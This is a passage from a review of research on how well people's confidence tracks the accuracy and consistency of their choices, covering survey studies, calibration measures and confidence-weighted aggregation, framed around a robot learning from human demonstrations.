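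*Discrete Choice under Preference Uncertainty* (Li and Mattsson, 1995) assumes that people know their own valuations incompletely and may therefore answer yes or no wrongly. Later researchers took from it the hypothesis that unsure people choose more randomly. Another approach is to recode an unsure "yes" as a "no", on the theory that people who doubt whether they would pay probably wouldn't. Regier and colleagues cite evidence that contingent valuation answers match real payments more closely when researchers keep only the most certain ones. But evidence for recoding, which treats doubt as a hidden refusal, does not support using a lower scale parameter, which treats doubt as noise.

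*Handling respondent uncertainty in choice experiments* (Lundhede, Olsen and colleagues, 2009) supports the hypothesis about noise. In two environmental surveys, respondents rated their certainty after every choice. When the researchers let the scale parameter depend on this rating, the unexplained variation in choices fell as certainty rose, but the model's overall performance improved little. Recoding unsure answers generally had no significant effect on estimates of willingness to pay and tended to make them less precise.

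According to Regier and colleagues, Beck, Rose and Hensher (2013) also found that surer choices were more consistent. Their adjustments for certainty substantially reduced willingness to pay, but they had no real payments to check the result against. Studies that included real payments reached conflicting results. Ready and colleagues (2010) closely matched real payments after recoding answers rated below 7 out of 10. Beck and colleagues (2016), with a threshold of 9, found that recoding worsened the mismatch and reweighting made no difference.

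Olsen and colleagues (2011) and Brouwer and colleagues (2010) both found that people felt more certain when the options differed more in estimated value. *Are there specific design elements of choice experiments and types of people* (Hensher, Rose and Beck, 2012) reports that, in a survey of car buyers in Sydney, certainty depended on how many of the cars were acceptable and on how the cars compared with one the respondent already knew.

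These differences in the gap could produce the association between certainty and consistency. Suppose two colleagues both have a β of 1. One loves flowers, which makes the safe route better by two units for that person, and the other is indifferent between the routes. The flower lover takes the safe route 88% of the time and feels sure, while the indifferent colleague takes it half the time and feels unsure. An analyst who assumes that both have the average gap of one unit needs β = 2 to explain the flower lover and β = 0 to explain the other. Certainty then appears to track β perfectly, although the two differ only in what they want. Lundhede and colleagues reduced this risk by using a model in which tastes vary between people, but no such model captures every gap exactly, and any part it misses can still look like a difference in noise.

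The rating also depends on how the question is worded. Hensher and colleagues asked respondents how certain they were that they would make the choice in a real market. Someone may be sure that a hybrid is the best of three cars and still doubt that they would buy one. Hensher and colleagues also list other possible influences on the rating, such as a wish to appear consistent. Some researchers use behavioural signs instead of asking. For instance, Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016) found in *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments* that response time was a better proxy for stated certainty than eye movements.

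### Flood protection in the Netherlands

Dekker, Hess and Brouwer (2016), in *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies*, tried to separate the certainty people report from the certainty that affects their choices. They used an early 2010 online survey in North and South Holland, where the government manages flood protection and few people have had to weigh their own flood risk against money.

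Each question offered two protection plans and the status quo. The plans reduced the chance of a flood, raised the compensation for damage or gave more time to evacuate, usually in return for a higher annual tax. After each choice, respondents answered "How certain are you of your choice?" on a five-point scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The analysis covered eight choices from each of 224 people, or 1,792 in all.

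The researchers let the scale parameter λ depend on uncertainty C through the formula

λ = exp(τC).

If τ is zero, uncertainty has no effect on noise, and if τ is negative, less certain people choose more randomly. When the researchers coded the answers from 0 ("very certain") to 4 ("very uncertain") and used them directly as C, they estimated τ at −0.40. Each step towards uncertainty multiplies the scale parameter by 0.67, and all four steps multiply it by 0.20. If a very certain person would choose the better of two plans 95% of the time, a very uncertain person facing the same difference in value would do so only 64% of the time.

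Dekker and colleagues give two reasons to distrust this estimate. People report their uncertainty imprecisely, and they feel less certain when the plans are close in value, so their reports partly reflect the difference in value. To avoid both problems, they predicted each person's uncertainty from characteristics such as gender, education and experience of floods, and from features of the question such as its difficulty. They used this prediction in place of the reported uncertainty. The estimate of τ became 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives no sign of an effect. They attribute this to the fact that the prediction leaves out lasting differences between people that the measured characteristics do not explain.

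Their preferred model treats C as a hidden variable that affects both the choice and the report. The report depends on C plus random error, and four estimated thresholds divide the result into the five response categories. This is one way to treat the report as another noisy observation. In this model, τ was −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

The two estimates, −0.40 and −0.10, are in different units, so comparing them directly overstates how much the effect shrinks. In the hidden-uncertainty model, one step on the response scale corresponds to about 2.9 units of C, the average distance between thresholds. Each step therefore multiplies the scale parameter by about 0.75, compared with 0.67 when the report enters directly. Treating the reports as noisy weakens the estimated effect of uncertainty by perhaps a quarter.

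In this survey, certainty ratings seem to have depended more on who was answering than on how hard the question was. In the hidden-uncertainty model, moving from the easiest question to the hardest raised C by about 0.8 units. Women were less certain than men by roughly the same amount on average. Lasting differences between people that the model could not explain were larger, with a standard deviation of 1.9 units. Some respondents gave the same certainty rating throughout.

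That comparison probably understates the role of difficulty. The researchers calculated each question's difficulty from a different group's choices, so their measure misses questions that were close for one person but easy for most others. The model reduces this problem by allowing for differences in taste, but the remaining link between uncertainty and λ may not be entirely due to noise.

Uncertain people also chose the status quo more often. The corresponding coefficient was −0.44 with the direct reports and −0.33 per unit of C in the hidden-uncertainty model. This habit, like a false belief, pushes choices in one direction, so lowering β does not correct for it.

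In a model that ignored uncertainty, some of the retreat to the status quo was counted as reluctance to pay. The median willingness to pay for a specified reduction in flood risk was €7.08 a year in that model, €7.85 in the one that used direct reports of uncertainty, and €7.68 in the one that treated uncertainty as hidden. These differences are well within the margin of error, since each figure has a standard deviation of about €1.6 or €1.7. A change in the scale parameter alone would not alter willingness to pay, because it leaves trade-offs unchanged. Dekker and colleagues conclude that the simpler method may be enough for a researcher who wants only willingness to pay, though they caution that this rests on a single survey.

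Dave, Toner and Chen (2023), in *Accounting for respondent's preference uncertainty in choice experiments*, tried another way to separate the sources of doubt. They asked residents of a noisy district of Lisbon to choose between apartments, and some of the questions offered answers from "Definitely A" through "Uncertain" to "Definitely B". They modeled the choice and the certainty level as a single response, and attributed correlation between answers with the same certainty level, such as "Definitely A" and "Definitely B", to the characteristics of the options. They found such correlations, but a person who habitually says "definitely" would produce them too.

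### People who are always certain

Regier and colleagues argue that average certainty can be misleading. An attentive person should be sure about easy choices and less sure about close ones, so someone who is equally certain about everything may not be paying attention. Like Ben's constant "60%", their reports have no resolution.

The researchers tested this with a survey of 812 French women about breast cancer screening and one of 1,200 Canadians about genetic test results. Respondents rated their certainty from 0 to 10 after each choice. About a fifth of each sample was "constantly certain", meaning their ratings averaged above 8 and varied less than those of other people with similarly high averages. This group's scale parameter was about 40% below the model's baseline in the French survey and 59% below it in the Canadian one. People whose ratings were high but more varied had scale parameters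 66% and 27% above the baseline, respectively. The certainty rating of an individual choice had no significant effect on the scale parameter in either survey, contrary to what Lundhede and colleagues and Dekker and colleagues found.

Constant certainty may look like a warning sign here because these models assumed that everyone had the same preferences, when many of the constantly certain people wanted something unusual. In the French survey, 17.5% of them refused screening in every question, compared with 6.2% of the whole sample. In the Canadian survey, 51.1% refused every test, compared with 18.3% overall. A woman who does not want screening under any of the conditions offered can be both certain and consistent. A model that assumes common preferences predicts that she will accept some of the offers, so it can only account for her refusals as noise. This is the same error as in the example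 of the two colleagues, except that here it makes a consistent person look careless.

Other results from the same surveys support this reading. When the researchers estimated preferences separately for each certainty group and let them vary within it, more preferences pointed in the expected direction in the constantly certain group. The number rose from five to seven out of eight in the French survey, and from eight to all ten in the Canadian one.

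The French survey also included a question in which one screening programme was better than the other in three respects and equal in the rest. Only 77% of the constantly certain women chose it, compared with 95% of those whose high certainty varied. But refusing both programmes counted as a failure, although it is a reasonable answer for someone who does not want to be screened. Without the women who refused screening in all the other questions, the figures are 93% and 95%. Some of the constantly certain respondents may still have been careless. They finished the questionnaires about two to three minutes sooner than people with high but variable certainty, though someone who had already decided to refuse would also finish sooner.

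Regier and colleagues also used certainty to weight each person's choices, much like a demonstration weight in machine learning. Weighting people by their average certainty made the Canadian estimates of willingness to pay less precise, with standard errors 7–9% larger. Weights that also rose with the variability of a person's certainty reduced the standard errors by 2–4% in the Canadian survey and by 23–69% in the French one. Neither survey included real purchases, so the gain in precision does not show that the estimates became more accurate. Weights that favour variable certainty also reduce the influence of people who consistently refuse, which may remove a real preference from the results.

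The choice of weight can change the conclusions as well as their precision. Areal and Perez (2025), in *Incorporating preference uncertainty in best worst scaling*, asked Argentinian wine consumers to pick the most and least important of six attributes, such as price or grape variety, on each of 16 cards. Some respondents also rated their certainty in each pick from 0 to 100, and the researchers multiplied each pick by that rating. The resulting ranking could differ from the unweighted one, depending partly on which measure of uncertainty they used. The survey had no independent check on which ranking was right. Weighting by certainty can also count strength of preference twice, because respondents will be surer when they pick an attribute that wins by a wide margin, and the weights will then extend its lead.

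### Certainty about values before the choice

One way to separate noise from the gap in value between options is to ask people how sure they are about each option before they compare them. In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) showed participants pictures of 150 snacks. Participants rated how pleased they would be to eat each one on a slider from 1 to 100 and said how sure they were of each rating. They also made 100 choices between pairs of snacks and reported their confidence in each choice. The researchers recruited 50 people online and excluded six who had not done the tasks properly.

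People's confidence in a choice between two snacks depended much more on the difference between their ratings of the snacks than on how certain they were about those ratings. The standardised effects were 0.276 for the difference and 0.068 for certainty. A rule that converted these confidence reports into β would therefore mostly measure how differently people rated the two snacks.

Certainty about the values might still predict noise in the choices, which is what a rule for β needs. The researchers estimated how steeply the log-odds of choosing a snack rose with its lead in the ratings. The slope was 0.077 per rating point for pairs with low value certainty and 0.042 steeper for pairs with high certainty. For a ten-point lead, these slopes imply that people would choose the higher-rated snack about 68% of the time when value certainty was low and 77% when it was high. This difference would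 be useful, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.108).

Even a real difference in slope could come from less stable ratings rather than noisier choices. In a companion experiment, Lee and Coricelli had people rate 200 snacks three times each, and ratings tended to vary more for the snacks people were less sure about (median correlation −0.245). The difference between two unstable ratings is a poor measure of the true gap, so the slope would be flatter for uncertain pairs even if people chose between them just as carefully.

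When two snacks had similar ratings, participants also tended to pick the one whose value they were surer of, although the ratings had a much larger effect on choices. Uncertainty shifted choices in a particular direction, as it did for the Dutch respondents who fell back on the status quo.

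## How well confidence tracks accuracy across tasks and domains

Taste in snacks has no right answer, so Lee and Coricelli could only compare people's choices with the ratings those people had given earlier. Psychologists more often study questions that have right answers, such as which of two lines is longer or which city is the capital of Australia, so they can check whether people are right more often when they feel sure. Usually people are, but the strength of the link varies widely between tasks, and on some questions the most confident people are the most likely to be wrong.

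### Measuring the link

A calibration curve plots the share of a person's answers that are correct at each level of stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. A curve below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a flat curve means the person's confidence has no resolution, since they are equally accurate at every confidence level.

To put a number on resolution, psychologists often use the gamma correlation. They take every pair of answers in which the person got one right and one wrong and was surer of one than of the other. If C is the number of pairs in which the person was surer of the right answer, and D is the number in which they were surer of the wrong one, then

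gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

At a gamma of 0, confidence carries no information. At 0.5, the person was surer of the right answer in 75% of the pairs.

Raw correlations like this one partly reflect how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the shopkeeper answers 100 easy questions about routes, gets 95 right and always says "90% sure", then answers 100 hard ones, gets 55 right and always says "60% sure". Within each set, the reports are as useless as Ben's. Yet gamma for all 200 answers is 0.88, because most of the right answers are in the easy set and most of the wrong ones are in the hard set. The shopkeeper can tell easy questions from hard ones, but that doesn't help a robot estimate β.

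Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) warn in *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* that raw measures also depend on how well the person does overall. Signal detection theory explains why. It assumes that each question gives the person a noisy signal, and that the person answers according to which side of a threshold the signal falls on. d′ is the distance between the average signals for the two possible answers, in standard deviations of the noise. An ideal judge bases confidence on how far the signal lies from the threshold. At d′ = 1, such a judge is right 69% of the time and, given one right and one wrong answer, is more confident in the right one 66% of the time. At d′ = 2, the figures are 84% and 80%. Both judges use all the information they have about their own errors, but the second scores higher on a raw measure of self-awareness.

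A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this by finding the d′ an ideal judge would need for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's did. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence reflected all the information behind their answers. If meta-d′ is lower, some of that information was lost.

Correlation and meta-d′ can give very different impressions of how well confidence tracks accuracy. In *Relation of life sciences students' metacognitive monitoring to neural activity*, Behrendt, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked 50 students to spot errors in diagrams of biological systems. The students were right 65% of the time and said they were confident about 75% of the time. The correlation between being confident and being right averaged only 0.10, but meta-d′ was 0.72 against a d′ of 0.90, so the students' confidence seems to have used most of the information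 they had. The correlation should matter more when a robot weights the students' answers, because confidence that makes good use of scant information is still a weak guide to which answers are right.

It also matters whether a study compares one person's answers or different people, because evidence that confidence tracks accuracy in one case does not establish it in the other. Weighting one person's demonstrations by confidence helps only if that person is surer of the better ones, while weighting several people against each other requires the surer people to be right more often on the same question.

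### Perception, memory and eyewitnesses

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) compared confidence between people on a visual task. Working alone, 38 participants judged which of two displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, which removed the influence of people who always sound sure. He then paired participants for the analysis only and, for each question, took the more confident partner's answer.

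This rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner and 67.0% for the worse one. It beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs, and it required no discussion or answer key. With groups of three, accuracy rose to 71.9%. Unscaled ratings produced the same pattern, which matters for a robot that has too few reports from each person to rescale them.

Confidence in memory can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Hoven and colleagues list several experiments in which healthy volunteers repeatedly checked the same object, such as a light switch, and became less confident in their memory of it. A demonstrator who repeats a task many times might lose confidence in the same way.

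Research on eyewitnesses shows that how well confidence tracks accuracy depends on when and how someone asks for it. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, concluded that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police run the line-up properly and record the confidence at the first identification. In a proper line-up, there is only one suspect, who does not stand out, the officer in charge does not know who the suspect is, and the witness is told beforehand that the culprit may not be there. Confidence expressed later in court is much less informative, because witnesses grow surer when an officer appears to confirm their choice. In many of the wrongful convictions that DNA tests later exposed, witnesses who sounded certain at trial had hesitated at first. A robot should likewise ask for confidence immediately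 after a demonstration, before it reacts in a way that the person could take as approval.

The response scale also affects how closely confidence appears to match accuracy. In *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* (Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald, 2026), 100 students listened to actors speaking one sentence in six emotional tones. They named each emotion and rated their confidence from 0 to 6, and the researchers divided the ratings by six to compare them with accuracy. For fear, average confidence was 0.34 and accuracy was 0.57. For sadness, the figures were 0.77 and 0.81. These gaps are not clear evidence of underconfidence, because someone who answers "2 out of 6" is not claiming to be right a third of the time. The scale also starts at zero, although a pure guess among six emotions is right 17% of the time. A robot that uses such a scale can compare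 one person's ratings with each other but cannot treat them as probabilities.

### Hard questions, forecasts and kinds of overconfidence

In general-knowledge quizzes, people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on very easy ones. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips described this hard-easy effect in their 1982 review *Calibration of Probabilities*. Confidence rises with accuracy, but by less. For example, a person who is right on 55% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones might have an average confidence of 70% on the hard questions and 90% on the easy ones.

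*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) explains that psychologists disagree about the cause. Some argue that researchers favor trick questions, which make people look overconfident even when their confidence is reasonable for ordinary questions. Several studies that drew questions at random from a natural category, such as facts about cities, greatly reduced or eliminated the effect, but others still found it. Another explanation is statistical. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other, so random error in confidence reports is enough to flatten the curve.

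Either way, a correction learned on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. If a robot learns from simple tasks with known rewards that the shopkeeper's "90%" means 95%, it may overestimate the shopkeeper's reliability on complicated routes.

*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is having an inflated view of your rank among other people, and overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. A shopkeeper who thinks eight of ten deliveries arrived on time when only six did is overestimating. A shopkeeper who is 90% sure that a delivery takes between 20 and 22 minutes, when half of them fall outside that range, is overprecise. Someone can overestimate without being overprecise, and vice versa. Moore and Healy found that people tend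 to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, whereas overprecision is more persistent.

How people are asked about their confidence can change how well calibrated they appear. According to Koriat, people who are overconfident when they rate each answer separately are often well calibrated or even underconfident when they estimate how many of their answers were right. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 people predicted a week of American football games. When asked afterwards to estimate their success, they said 58.7%, slightly below the 60.6% they got right.

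The average hid much larger individual errors. The typical participant's estimate was 15.7 percentage points from their actual score. But each person predicted only 12 to 16 games, so luck alone would put even a perfectly calibrated person about 10 points off on average. A robot that has seen only a dozen of someone's successes and failures likewise cannot yet tell poor calibration from luck.

The football predictors took part once and did not learn from week to week. Quick feedback seems to improve calibration. Weather forecasters, who find out within a day whether it rained, were the best-calibrated group in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Few demonstrators find out as quickly or clearly whether they were right.

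### Confidence follows the common answer

Koriat's explanation of when confidence tracks accuracy began with an early experiment in which he asked people to match pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages with their English equivalents. They did better than chance and seemed to know when they were right. They matched 53.6% of the pairs correctly when they called their answer a wild guess and 65.9% when they thought it reasonably likely to be right. It was unclear how people could judge their guesses about a language they had never heard.

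Koriat suspected that people were more confident in answers that most others would also give, and that those answers happened to be right. To separate popularity from correctness, he added many word pairs that most people matched wrongly. On these pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

The pattern held for general knowledge. Koriat gave 41 people 105 questions, including many he chose because they mislead people. On questions that most people answered correctly, gamma averaged 0.47, so in pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant was surer of the right one about 74% of the time. On questions that most people got wrong, gamma was −0.24, and the figure fell to 38%. For example, someone who correctly names Oslo as the capital of Norway is likely to be surer than someone who chooses Copenhagen, but someone who wrongly names Sydney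 as the capital of Australia is also likely to be surer than someone who chooses Canberra.

In his model, a person choosing between two answers thinks of a small sample of considerations, perhaps seven, each of which favours one answer. They choose the answer with more support, and the more one-sided the sample, the surer they feel. People with similar experience draw on a similar stock of considerations. Suppose 70% of that stock favours Sydney. With samples of seven, 87% of people will choose Sydney, and 38% of those will have at least six considerations on their side. Only 3% of the people who choose Canberra will have at least six on theirs. These percentages depend on the sample size and how the stock is split, not on which answer is correct.

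The model explains why following the more confident person can reduce accuracy. Koriat repeated his pairing exercise with judgments about the lengths of irregular lines and the areas of shapes, and included many items that most people misjudge.

| | Items most people get right | Items most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better partner | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Surer partner | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Less sure partner | 79.3% | 31.9% |

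If the partners settled disagreements by tossing a coin, they would be right 82.6% of the time on ordinary items and 25.9% of the time on misleading ones. Following the more confident partner instead raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on ordinary items and lowers it by 6.0 on misleading ones. On these figures, the rule improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 36% of the items are misleading. Koriat chose the misleading items deliberately, so his experiments do not show how common such items are elsewhere.

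A robot that counted every vote equally would also get most of the misleading items wrong if it polled enough people. Weighting by confidence makes the robot assign a higher probability to the same wrong answers. Such mistakes can happen when a false belief is common, for instance if most of the shopkeeper's staff wrongly think the park gate closes at five.

The effect was weaker when Koriat compared two answers from the same person. Fifty people judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and he took whichever answer they had been surer of. This raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5% on ordinary items and lowered it from 25.0% to 24.1% on misleading ones, though the drop could be chance. People often gave the same answer both times, so choosing the surer one often made no difference. Weighting one demonstrator's repeated attempts by confidence may be safer than weighting different demonstrators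 against each other, but it also offers less to gain.

To use confidence safely, an observer would need to recognise misleading questions in advance. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, commenting on these results in The Psychologist, called this an important open question. An observer that could recognise them should follow the less confident person on those questions.

### Markets, auctions and committees

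Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested what happens when confident people count for more. They gave online participants 15 short problems on which people are known to make mistakes, and the full set of experiments covered 2,153 people and almost 70,000 decisions. One group of 334 people stated the percentage chance that each of their answers was the best possible one. Others entered one of three institutions in groups of ten, where they could decide how much influence their answer would have:

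- In a betting market, each person could stake up to 100 points on their own answer. The market price was the share of all the points that people had staked on correct answers.
- In an auction, people bid for a bonus that paid out only if their own answer was correct. The five highest bidders won.
- In a committee, each person could cast up to 100 votes for their own answer. Everyone earned more if a larger share of the votes went to the correct answer.

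The committee is close to a robot that multiplies each person's demonstration by a weight. If xᵢ is 1 when person i is right and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is the number of votes they cast, the correct answer's share of the vote is

Σ xᵢvᵢ / Σ vᵢ.

The correct answer's share of the votes equals the share it would get if everyone cast the same number, plus the covariance between being right and the number of votes cast, divided by the average number of votes per person. In the researchers' example, five of ten people are right and cast 100 votes each. Of the five who are wrong, one casts 100 votes and the others cast none. The correct answer's share is 83%, compared with 50% under equal voting.

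The formula also implies that general overconfidence shrinks any gain from weighting but does not turn it into a loss. If everyone casts 20 extra votes, the covariance stays the same and the average number of votes rises. Weighting causes a loss only if the people who are wrong cast more votes, on average, than the people who are right.

Participants were overconfident on all 15 problems. Only 28% of their answers were correct, yet their confidence averaged 76% on correct answers and 64% on wrong ones. Even this 12-point gap overstates how well they could judge their own answers, because it pools all the problems, and people were both more confident and more often correct on the easier ones.

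Within single problems, the correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 and was negative in six of the 15. The table shows the problems with the lowest and highest correlations, and the results when people chose their own influence.

| Mistake | Correlation of confidence with being right | Effect on the group's error |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a run of heads to end (gambler's fallacy) | 0.39 | Large reduction |
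| Underestimating compound growth | Clearly positive | Large reduction |
| Reasoning too few steps ahead | Clearly positive | Large reduction |
| Treating overlapping reports as independent (correlation neglect) | About zero | Little change |
| Misjudging how payoffs change behaviour in a game | Low | None, or slightly worse |
| Using an average tax rate where the marginal rate matters | Negative | Little change |
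| Expecting extreme results to continue (ignoring regression to the mean) | −0.13 | None, or slightly worse |

The error clearly grew in a bidding problem that produces the "winner's curse". The bidder offers to buy a company from a seller who knows its value, and often forgets that the seller will accept only if the company is worth less than the offer. People who avoided this mistake bet slightly less on their answers than people who made it. The auction's winners were right less often than the group as a whole. In the problem about reasoning several steps ahead, by contrast, the auction achieved 70% of the possible improvement.

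Across the 15 problems, the correlation between confidence and accuracy predicted how much the institutions helped (r = 0.76). The relationship was stronger when the same people stated their confidence and then chose their influence (r = 0.93). The average level of overconfidence was a much weaker predictor (about −0.3, not statistically significant). So for a weighted vote, whether more confident people are more likely to be right matters far more than how well calibrated their confidence is.

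It is hard to predict on which problems confidence will track accuracy. Enke and colleagues asked 38 researchers, mostly behavioural or experimental economists, to predict their results, and the researchers overestimated both the correlations and the benefits. One clue, consistent with Koriat's findings, is how many participants agree. In two problems where the correlation was near zero, about half of all participants gave the same answer, as one would expect if an intuition had misled them. In three problems with positive correlations, no more than 30% did. Only nine of the 15 problems allowed this comparison, and the pattern was noisy. Enke and colleagues also chose all 15 because people do badly on them, so the average correlation is weak evidence about everyday tasks.

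If the pattern of demonstrators' mistakes does indicate whether their confidence tracks accuracy, a robot could check that pattern before weighting demonstrations by confidence. Scattered mistakes would suggest that the task is merely difficult, in which case weighting by confidence may help. Many identical demonstrations could reflect either a shared error or the best route.

### Accuracy without an answer key

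Researchers can't check the shopkeeper's preference between flowers and speed against a known correct answer. To judge whether the shopkeeper's confidence is justified, they have to choose another standard, and each option has its own flaws.

One standard for accuracy is consistency. Koriat (2013), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, asked 41 students 60 questions, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat, and repeated the questions five times over two sessions a week apart. On average, students repeated their first choice 97% of the time. When their answers to a question varied, they were more confident when they made their more usual choice. Their confidence in their first choice also predicted whether they would repeat it.

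If someone picks the better route with probability p each time, they will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 61% at p = 0.73 and 91% at p = 0.95. So repeated choices, like ordinary ones, reveal only the product βΔ.

Measuring consistency also doesn't catch errors that people repeat. In Koriat's general-knowledge data, people's confidence was 12.4 points too high as a prediction of whether they were right, but 12.8 points too low as a prediction of whether they would give the same answer again. The first figure comes from a set with many misleading questions. An observer who judged those people by consistency would have called them underconfident.

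In the preference study, students were surer of preferences that most other students shared, although no answer was more correct than another. Weighting people by confidence could therefore unfairly bias the learned reward towards common tastes. But many of the constantly certain respondents in Regier and colleagues' surveys held unusual views, so this is not inevitable.

Like Lee and Coricelli, other researchers have compared people's choices with their earlier ratings of the options. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (2021) reports that people chose less consistently between items whose ratings had varied more, but that the total value of the two items made no difference to consistency. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025), people were more confident when all the options were attractive, but their choices were no more consistent. A demonstrator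 choosing between two good routes may therefore sound surer than one choosing between two bad routes, without being any more reliable.

The evidence on value certainty is mixed. The study of triplets found no link between value certainty and consistency (p = 0.85). *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (2025) found that choices matched earlier ratings better when people were surer of both items' values (p = 0.019). Certainty reports are also unstable, which makes a link harder to detect. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (2020), people rated the same items twice. Their value ratings correlated at 0.86 between the two occasions, but their certainty ratings at only 0.47. By the usual theory of measurement error, a report that unreliable cannot correlate with anything else above about 0.69.

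A second standard is whether people later change their minds. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* that people were more likely to reverse a choice they had been unsure about when they faced it again. The effect was strongest among those whose confidence reports were most accurate.

Confidence may make people stick with a choice, as well as predict that they will. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), researchers altered a visual task so that 28 participants felt slightly surer without becoming more accurate. The people whose confidence rose most changed their minds less often (r = −0.69). *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022) suggests one way this could happen. After a confident choice, people spent longer looking at the option they had chosen, and those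 who did so most were less likely to switch. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* (2020), people were more likely to repeat a previous answer if they had been confident in it, even after the researchers controlled for response time. When a demonstrator sticks to a confident choice, this is therefore not independent confirmation of it.

The third standard is success against a stated goal, as in a known-reward task. The observer knows the right answer and can measure how much reward the person lost. This measure suits β better than the right-or-wrong scoring of most confidence studies, because a route that is almost the best is almost as good. But the standard tests only planning and execution. Someone who can judge how well they followed an assigned goal may still be a poor judge of what they want.

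### Demonstrations of skill

Most of this evidence comes from single choices between two answers, whereas a demonstration may involve dozens of movements. Confidence may track accuracy better in physical tasks. Cash and colleagues cite a study by Hildenbrand and Sanchez that found higher resolution in these tasks than in cognitive ones. Someone who steers a robot into a flower bed can see the mistake, but believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia produces no such signal.

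In *Performance monitoring for sensorimotor confidence*, Locke, Mamassian and Landy (2020) studied a task similar to a demonstration. Participants used a mouse to follow a moving target hidden in a cloud of dots, then said whether they had tracked it better or worse than their own average. Their judgments were better than chance, but errors near the end of a trial influenced those judgments more than earlier errors did. If the same is true of people steering robots, a demonstrator who starts badly and finishes smoothly will be too confident in the whole demonstration.

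False feedback can distort confidence in physical tasks too. Hoven and colleagues describe two experiments in which people tensed a muscle and judged how tense it was while seeing misleading readings. People with obsessive-compulsive tendencies relied more on the false readings and were less confident in their judgments, but the readings affected their actual muscle tension about as much as other people's.

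Koriat's findings probably carry over to the part of a demonstration that involves deciding what to do. Demonstrators who share a mistaken idea of the best route will tend to be sure of it, however well they can judge their own steering. A single confidence report for the whole demonstration mixes these two kinds of confidence, and it can be hard to interpret even when the person is well calibrated. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right has only a 36% chance of a flawless demonstration, so a report of "36% sure" could come from a demonstrator who is reliable at every step. A robot that sets β for individual actions should therefore ask about individual steps or short stretches of the route.

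## How expertise and individual differences change the link

If two couriers both say they are "90% sure" of a route, a robot that sets β from the report will assign them the same β. That is right only if both couriers mean the same thing by "90%". One may say it about everything, while the other says it only about routes they have driven a hundred times.

### A habit of sounding sure

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four tasks with 40 questions each. Participants recalled word pairs, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and added up the numbers in a string of letters and digits shown for one second. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. People who gave high ratings in one task tended to give high ratings in the others, with correlations between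 0.19 and 0.39.

The researchers also asked whether people who are good at knowing when they are right in one task are good at it in the others. They measured this skill as metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which is 1 for an ideal judge. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69 in a statistical model that pooled information across participants, and five of the six were clearly above zero. When the researchers estimated each person's efficiency separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two were significant.

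Mazancieux and colleagues blame the small number of questions. In their simulations, the pooled model came closer to the true correlations with 40 answers per task, but had no such advantage with 400. Their preregistered analysis did not include the pooled model, so the higher correlations need replication. Even if those correlations are right, they describe how far the skill carries over between tasks in the population. A robot deciding how far to trust one courier needs that courier's own score, which 40 answers estimate only imprecisely.

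Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, recruited 473 people online for a dot-counting task and a quiz about which of two countries has more inhabitants, with about 140 questions in each. People's tendency to give high confidence ratings correlated at 0.52 between the two tasks, while metacognitive efficiency correlated at only 0.09. The researchers caution that efficiency may be harder to measure, and they estimated it for each person separately, so the 0.09 is weak evidence against a general skill.

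A demonstrator's average confidence is much easier to measure than their ability to tell when they are right. Suppose the shopkeeper makes 40 choices in a task where the rewards are known, and gets ten wrong. If the confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the robot can estimate the shopkeeper's average confidence with a standard error of about 3 points. Suppose also that when each right choice is paired with each wrong one, the shopkeeper is more confident in the right choice in 70% of pairs. The standard error of that figure is about 10 points, so the robot can hardly rule out 50%, which would mean the ratings carry no information about which choices were right. The robot would need several hundred choices to measure this ability as precisely as average confidence.

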